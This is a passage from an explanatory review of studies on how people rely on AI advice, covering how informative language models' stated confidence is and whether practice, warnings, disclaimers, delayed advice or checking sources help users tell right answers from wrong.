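|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Wrong AI answers people switched to | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Correct AI answers people did not switch to | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

(The rates in the third row look high because they seem to include cases where the person had already given the correct answer.)

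The overconfident AI's figures ran from 65% to 95%, so a person who thought her own chance of being right was 65% would almost always have followed it. The underconfident AI's ran from 45% to 75%, so she would often have ignored it. Miscalibration therefore mostly changed how readily people accepted the AI's answers, like a change in *c*. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that its confidence was off. The experiment doesn't isolate calibration perfectly, because fixing the average and range of the figures doesn't guarantee the same ranking of answers in every group.

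Telling people that their AI was miscalibrated didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI correctly identified the fault. People switched to fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers (31.6%), but they also followed less of its correct advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the gain in the earlier experiment.

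Participants who were told that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than uninformed participants did and adopted them about as often, although they should have followed it more. They seem to have concluded from its inaccurate confidence figures that the AI was bad, even though it was right 70% of the time. The description of overconfidence may have made overcorrection more likely, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

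A more recent experiment reports a much larger effect of calibration, but the experiment also varied discrimination. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each, of which people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone. A scripted AI then suggested an answer to each puzzle with high, medium or low confidence, and 10 of its answers were correct. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with "well-calibrated" confidence and by only 2 on those with "miscalibrated" confidence.

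Fregosi and colleagues called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse held. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, applying it only to a set of answers. By the paper's definition, 8 puzzles were calibrated and 7 were miscalibrated, and the AI had medium confidence on the other 5. Within the calibrated puzzles, the AI's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Within the miscalibrated ones, it ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so the AUC is 0. The two groups differ in the direction of this ranking, which no strictly increasing rescaling of confidence could reverse.

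A wrong answer counts as calibrated if its stated confidence is low and miscalibrated if it is high. The study's index of how readily people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one is therefore the same for calibrated and low-confidence advice (0.14), and the same for miscalibrated and high-confidence advice (0.46). The experiment does show that people follow high-confidence advice and disregard low-confidence advice, whether or not it is right. The stated confidence was misleading almost as often as it was helpful, so they would have done well to ignore it. If they had accepted every answer, they would have solved half the puzzles, about twice as many as people solve alone. The size of the 18-point difference is less certain, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same advice, and one set may have been easier to improve on.

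### How informative current models' confidence is

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.765, but GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649. He ran the tests in March and April 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of those he tested.

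Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the questions correctly. If its confidence fits the equal-spread model, a user who checked the least confident fifth of its answers would find about 62% of the errors, and about 85% of the answers she checked would be correct. With GPT-5.4's AUC and the same error rate, she would find about 37% of the errors, compared with 20% if she chose answers at random. These figures are rough because models often give many answers the same high confidence.

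The AUC can rise without users being better warned of the remaining errors. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with confidence of at least 70. On the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 was different because average confidence on the mistakes that both models made fell from 89 to 81, which gave users slightly more reason to doubt those answers.

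An overall AUC may also hide weak results in some subjects. Across the 33 models, AUC averaged 0.750 on applied and professional questions and about 0.66 on formal reasoning and natural science. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485, slightly below chance, on natural science, although Cacioli treats results for single models as exploratory.

He is an independent researcher who used one prompt and one set of questions, so other ways of asking may give different results. His second version removes 980 confidence values that his software had inserted by default. For 20 of the models, he also had data from a test in which the model decides after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. How well a model told its right answers from its wrong ones on that test didn't predict its AUC on MMLU at all.

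How well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones also depends on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence on trivia questions had an AUC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet, but each model answered only 99 questions, and DeepSeek got about nine wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge authors' ages from their writing. For five of the six, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers, so sending the least confident answers to a human reviewer would have worked no better than sending random ones, or would have worked worse.

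*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence varies less between easy and hard questions than their accuracy does, so a stated 90% might be about right on everyday questions and far too high on a specialist topic. Stated confidence also may not be mainly an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in four models that don't reason at length before answering, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct.

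Developers can also use the probability that a model assigns to its chosen option. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.78 to 0.90 for such probabilities in six models. However, a model with a higher AUC can be wrong more often when it is very confident, which matters to a user who relies only on very confident answers. Kev 4B had the lowest AUC (0.784), but only 3% of its answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong. Solar Decide had a higher AUC (0.811), but 11% of its answers at that level were wrong, because it assigned such high probabilities to 1,017 answers, compared with only 199 for Kev 4B.

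### Whether users act on it

People respond to stated confidence, as they did in the experiments with city photographs and logic puzzles, but with real chatbot output this has not reliably led to better decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw a figure for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with uncertain words in darker red. Participants could search the web and open links.

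None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, while the other two displays made them less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the questions may have been too difficult. The confidence figures may also have been uninformative, since the researchers deliberately didn't select them for quality, and they note that models are often overconfident when wrong. A word can also get a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, even when the model isn't uncertain about the fact.

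Other recent results are similarly modest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people overrode wrong answers most often when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities, but the differences from other kinds of support weren't statistically significant in that task.

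Confidence figures may discourage people from checking. In the medical study, participants who saw a figure for each step of the reasoning searched the web and opened links less than those who saw none, but they were no more accurate. Checking less is a good way to save time only if the figures identify the wrong answers.

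## Do practice, warnings and checking help?

A user who accepts too many wrong answers could practise with the AI, read a warning about its mistakes, or check its answers against another source. The table below shows how such measures affect how well users tell correct answers from wrong ones and, separately, how readily they accept answers in general. The evidence for each row follows the table.

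| Measure | Discrimination | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with immediate feedback | Rose sharply with very informative confidence figures | Fell slightly |
| Seeing the AI make mistakes | May fall for a while | Fell |
| One warning at the start | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclaimer on every answer | Rose on one task but not another | Fell |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Little change | Fell on one task |
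| Leaving the user to work out the AI's answer | Mixed | Fell |
| Advice only after a disagreement | Little change | Rose slightly |
| Checking a source | Rises if the source is reliable | Depends on what the user finds |

### Practice with feedback

The clearest evidence that practice can help comes from *Learning to Trust*, in which Li and Steyvers gave 200 people 50 trials each of judging whether an AI's answer was correct. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI picked as most common and how confident it was. After making their judgement, they found out immediately whether it was right, and earned a cent if it was. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

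The AI was correct half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions of its confidence figures. The standard figures were typically about 73% when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident figures were about 88% and 50%, and the underconfident ones about 50% and 12%. The fourth version reversed the standard figures, so confidence was higher when the AI was wrong.

The table compares the first ten trials with the last ten. The d′ values are calculated from the acceptance rates, and the first rate for the overconfident AI is inferred from the other figures.

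| AI's confidence | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% | 62% → 86% | 0.63 → 2.20 |
| Overconfident | 72% → 92% | 62% → 19% | 55% → 87% | 0.28 → 2.28 |
| Reversed | 51% → 73% | 68% → 35% | 42% → 69% | −0.44 → 1.00 |

With the underconfident AI, the share of right judgements rose from 62% to 88%. In every group, people came to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which a change in response bias alone can't produce. But many people in the group shown reversed figures failed to learn them. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

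Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parameters. *Baseline trust* (*b*) is a person's tendency to trust the AI whatever its confidence, and *confidence sensitivity* (*w*) is how strongly her trust follows the AI's confidence. If *s* is the stated confidence and *v* is her estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, then

logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*s*)

Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 trusts each answer exactly as much as its confidence figure. The average participant started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so their trust was 65% for an answer with 50% confidence and 89% for one with 90% confidence.

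After each trial, both parameters change in proportion to the person's error, which is the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was correct, 0 if it was wrong) minus her estimate:

new *b* = *b* + α_b × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α_w × (*g* − *v*) × logit(*s*)

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, set the size of each step and differ between correct and wrong answers. If the AI states 90% confidence and is wrong, the rates the researchers estimated for the overconfident AI (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*) imply that an average participant's trust in the next answer falls from 89% to 82% if the AI states 90% confidence again, and from 65% to 55% if it states 50%.

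By the last trial, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for all three AIs that were more often right when they were more confident. These values imply that people accepted answers more often than not once confidence passed about 66% for the overconfident AI and 29% for the underconfident one. The best cut-offs were 75% and 25%, so people had corrected most of the miscalibration themselves.

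With the reversed confidence figures, successful learners reached a sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. The others ended at 0.01, so they had stopped following the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to interpret it in reverse.

People would probably learn much less in an ordinary chat. The confidence figures had a d′ of 4, and a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The most informative model in Cacioli's tests had an AUC of 0.806, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a perfect learner would judge only about 73% correctly from that model's confidence figures.

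Feedback is also much rarer outside the laboratory. Participants got feedback on about 25 wrong answers in about nine minutes. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a user would have to get feedback on about 500 answers to learn of as many errors. She might also switch topics or get a new version of the model in the meantime, and the experiment didn't test whether the learning carries over.

Participants did not learn to recognize a mistake from its content, because the AI's confidence was the only information they had for judging its answers. This may be why feedback helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones here but did not help participants in Stone and Opel's art history experiment, who saw no confidence figures.

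### After the AI makes mistakes

Feedback can also make people worse at judging an AI if its mistakes are misleading. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged 60 answers to made-up questions and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The AI's confidence was usually a good guide. Someone who accepted every answer with confidence above 45% would have judged about 91% correctly. But after the first ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence of at least 70%.

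That group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who saw no such run. The run itself could account for part of the gap in judgement, since its figures would have misled almost anyone. A follow-up varied the length of the run from one to nine answers. From question 41 on, well after the run had ended, these groups judged between 82% and 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no run. They also still bet less, 5.3 to 6.4 cents compared with 6.8.

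The group with five misleading answers had almost recovered its accuracy by then (90%) but placed the lowest bets. So people may stay wary even after their judgement has mostly recovered. But bets are only a rough measure of trust in the AI, because participants could also bet that it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so readers can't calculate d′.

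Underconfident correct answers lowered people's earnings slightly less than overconfident wrong answers did. People earned about 5.2 cents per question with no run of misleading confidence, 4.2 cents after a run of underconfident correct answers and 4.0 cents after a run of overconfident wrong ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* measured how strongly people react to ordinary mistakes. Participants watched the AI fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on new ones, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

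Someone who expected a 90% chance of success and didn't mind risk would bid 45 cents, and someone who expected a 50% chance would bid 25. By that standard, people reacted in the right direction but too weakly. The low bids after one error may not reflect distrust, because success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the AI, and people often dislike risk. Whether the AI had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

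### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning could lower trust before the user sees any mistakes. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested this with 131 people in four experiments. Participants either classified images as real or AI-generated, or sorted images of abstract shapes into two types. They did this first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, but only 45% of the time in the middle.

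The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but made some errors. They encouraged one group to use its advice. They told the other group that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors, and advised them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The warning didn't help. The study's d′ measures how well people classified the images, not how well they told right advice from wrong. With advice, it rose by 0.85 over working alone in the warned group and by 0.89 in the unwarned group. Warned participants gained slightly less from correct advice and may have been harmed slightly less by wrong advice, though the difference in harm could easily be chance.

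According to the study's abstract, the warning made performance worse, but the discussion describes no change, with a small tendency towards worse performance. The discussion fits the results better, because the two main estimates overlap and performance was better with the warning in one of the four experiments. The analysis also gave strong evidence that acceptance rates didn't differ between the groups. Participants reported less trust and more distrust after the AI's accuracy dropped, but their performance was no better at the end than at the start.

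This warning appeared only before the task. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer that accompanied every answer, along with two other ways to make people more careful. They gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which people had to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good about half the time. A quarter of the participants saw each of these:

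- the plain advice
- the advice with a reminder to verify it
- the advice with uncertain words in red or pink
- an argument for the answer or most of a calculation, without the answer itself

The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, advice counted as good if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it. d′ and *c* are calculated from the two rates.

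| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| **Jars** | | | | |
| Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
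| Answer left out | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0.13 |

On the jars, the disclaimer led people to follow less of both the good and the bad advice, as one would expect from a general call for caution, and d′ stayed the same. On the logic questions, it led them to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad. This was the only significant improvement Bo and colleagues found in what they call the appropriate reliance ratio, the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed.

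However, that ratio depends on strictness as well as discrimination. B's ratio is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. When he became stricter in the earlier example, accepting 76% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, his ratio rose to 3.8 although his d′ stayed the same. The disclaimer's effect on d′ in the logic questions, 0.44, is more promising, but a rough calculation from the number of cases gives a standard error of about 0.3. The improvement in the ratio was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and it was one of many comparisons.

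If the effect is real, the reminder may have made people reread the question and compare it with the AI's argument. The logic questions contained everything needed to find the answer, so careful reading could reveal an error. Rereading advice about a jar of beans would help less because nobody could count the hidden beans. Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they were not supposed to follow the reminder by looking up the answer.

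Leaving out the answer also had drawbacks on the jar task. People spent nearly twice as much time on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, and became no more likely to follow good advice than bad. Bo and colleagues suggest that many didn't think the final calculation was worth the effort. None of the three measures significantly changed people's accuracy on either task.

*Interacting with fallible AI* suggests that a disclaimer on every answer might work better than one at the start, but users may learn to ignore it. Each participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the disclaimer only four times, while a chatbot user sees it hundreds of times, usually next to a correct answer.

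Even a warning that changes only response bias can be useful when a missed error would do serious harm. It might counteract the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare.

### Changing when the advice appears

Another approach is to make people think before they see what the AI recommends. The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), used a nutrition task. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several such designs together reduced overreliance in that test, compared with showing explanations straight away. One design showed explanations only on request, but its separate effect is unclear because Buçinca and colleagues reported the combined results. A later study by Papenkordt found that people who requested explanations relied on the AI more, which reduced underreliance but not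 overreliance.

Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face recognition model supplied the advice and was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could see the model's advice by pressing a key. They did so for 26.5% of the pairs and usually followed it. When they didn't ask for advice, they avoided some of the model's errors but made more of their own. Overall, they did about as well as when the advice was always visible.

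In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's verdict and could also ask for a similarity rating. They asked for it on 12% of the pairs where the verdict was correct and 20% of those where it was wrong, so asking was a weak sign of an error. By Bayes' rule, about 12% of the verdicts they asked about were wrong, compared with 7.5% of all verdicts. But the rating didn't help them. The model had based its verdict on the same rating, calling any pair rated above 60% a match, so the rating was not an independent check.

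In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first, saw the model's verdict only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. In another condition, they saw the verdict from the start. The next table shows how often their answers matched the verdict, calculated from the reported shares of each type of decision.

| | Matched correct verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts | d′ | *c* |
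|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89% | 26% | 1.90 | −0.30 |
| Final answer, with advice only after a disagreement | 96% | 38% | 2.03 | −0.70 |
| Answer with advice from the start | 94% | 28% | 2.13 | −0.49 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That is true of the advice people saw, but the kind of advice they saw differed between conditions. People in the delayed condition answered first and saw advice only when it contradicted them, while much of the advice in the other condition agreed with what people would have said anyway. Across all decisions, people in the delayed condition matched the model's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. This was partly because they made the same mistake as the model in about a quarter of the cases where it was wrong, and so saw no advice that might have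 made them reconsider.

The difference in d′ is small and rests on only three wrong verdicts per person in each condition, so timing seems to have had little effect on discrimination. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between delayed advice (93.2%) and advice from the start (92.3%). In both conditions, people probably separated right verdicts from wrong ones well because they could judge the faces themselves. Their first answers, before any advice, had a d′ of 1.90.

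### Why checking differs from caution

A general warning appears with correct and wrong answers alike, so it gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. In the running example, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4 both before and after the warning. A user can only respond by changing how much evidence she requires before accepting an answer, unless the warning prompts her to use information she had overlooked.

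Checking can change the estimated chance that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose 20% of the AI's answers are wrong, and a source confirms 90% of its correct answers and contradicts 90% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer is then nine times as likely as a correct one to be contradicted, so a contradiction raises the chance of an error to 69%. A confirmation lowers the chance from 20% to under 3%.

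The table compares caution with checking for A and B, assuming the source's mistakes are unrelated to B's. Each user accepts a checked answer if the source confirms it.

| | Checks | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts everything | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| A is warned and rejects a random 20 | 0 | 64 | 16 | 68 | 0 |
| A checks everything | 100 | 72 | 2 | 90 | 2.56 |
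| B uses his own judgement | 0 | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 |
| B is warned and becomes stricter | 0 | 61 | 4 | 77 | 1.53 |
| B checks the 20 answers he doubts | 20 | 79 | 9 | 90 | 2.43 |

The warning makes both users accept fewer wrong answers, but they make fewer right judgements overall because they also reject more correct answers. Checking improves both users' results. B needs 20 checks to make as many right judgements as A makes with 100, because more than half of the answers he doubts are wrong. But he still accepts 9 wrong answers, compared with her 2, because he never checks the ones that look good to him.

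### Who checks, and with what

B's advantage depends on choosing the right answers to check, and people don't seem to do this well. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

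Checking depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people visited a non-AI website on all six questions, while 63 never did. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked correct and incorrect chatbot answers. People were somewhat more likely to visit a non-AI website if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general.

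These attitudes mostly affected response bias. People who trusted chatbots more agreed more with both correct and wrong answers, while those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed less with both. A warm, friendly chatbot style had a similar effect to higher trust. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the increase in agreement with wrong answers, but the estimated increase for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance.

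Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. The choice of questions may explain this, because the researchers looked for ones where search results conflict and took the wrong options from misleading results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot gave the *Anopheles* mosquito, which a hasty search might seem to confirm. A user has to check the exact claim, not just find a page on the same topic. In the experiment on research articles described earlier, where the source settled the question, people with access to it reached a d′ of almost 2.

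Participants who visited other AI tools or sent the chatbot more messages tended to be more accurate. But when the analysis separated the chatbot's correct and wrong answers, the link with other AI tools was significant only for correct ones. Checking with a second AI may therefore have reassured people about correct answers without reliably helping them spot wrong ones. Participants also chose which tools to use, so those who consulted another AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

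How people work with an answer may also affect whether they catch its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's responses. People who let little of it into their work tended to read the task carefully first and edit the text they pasted, while those who let more through often skipped the initial reading and repeatedly copied whole sections.

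Some of the second group were right to hesitate, but they put their follow-up questions to the same chatbot that had made the error, and then accepted the false information. These patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues measured only overreliance.

Asking the same chatbot again, or asking it for a two-sided explanation, can bring up useful arguments, but they come from the model that may have made the mistake. A second AI could make the same mistake if it learned from similar text. Suppose it confirms 90% of the first AI's correct answers but also 60% of its wrong ones. Its agreement then lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to about 14%, compared with under 3% for the more independent source. Its disagreement is more informative and raises the chance to 50%, which is a good reason to look for a source that can settle the question.
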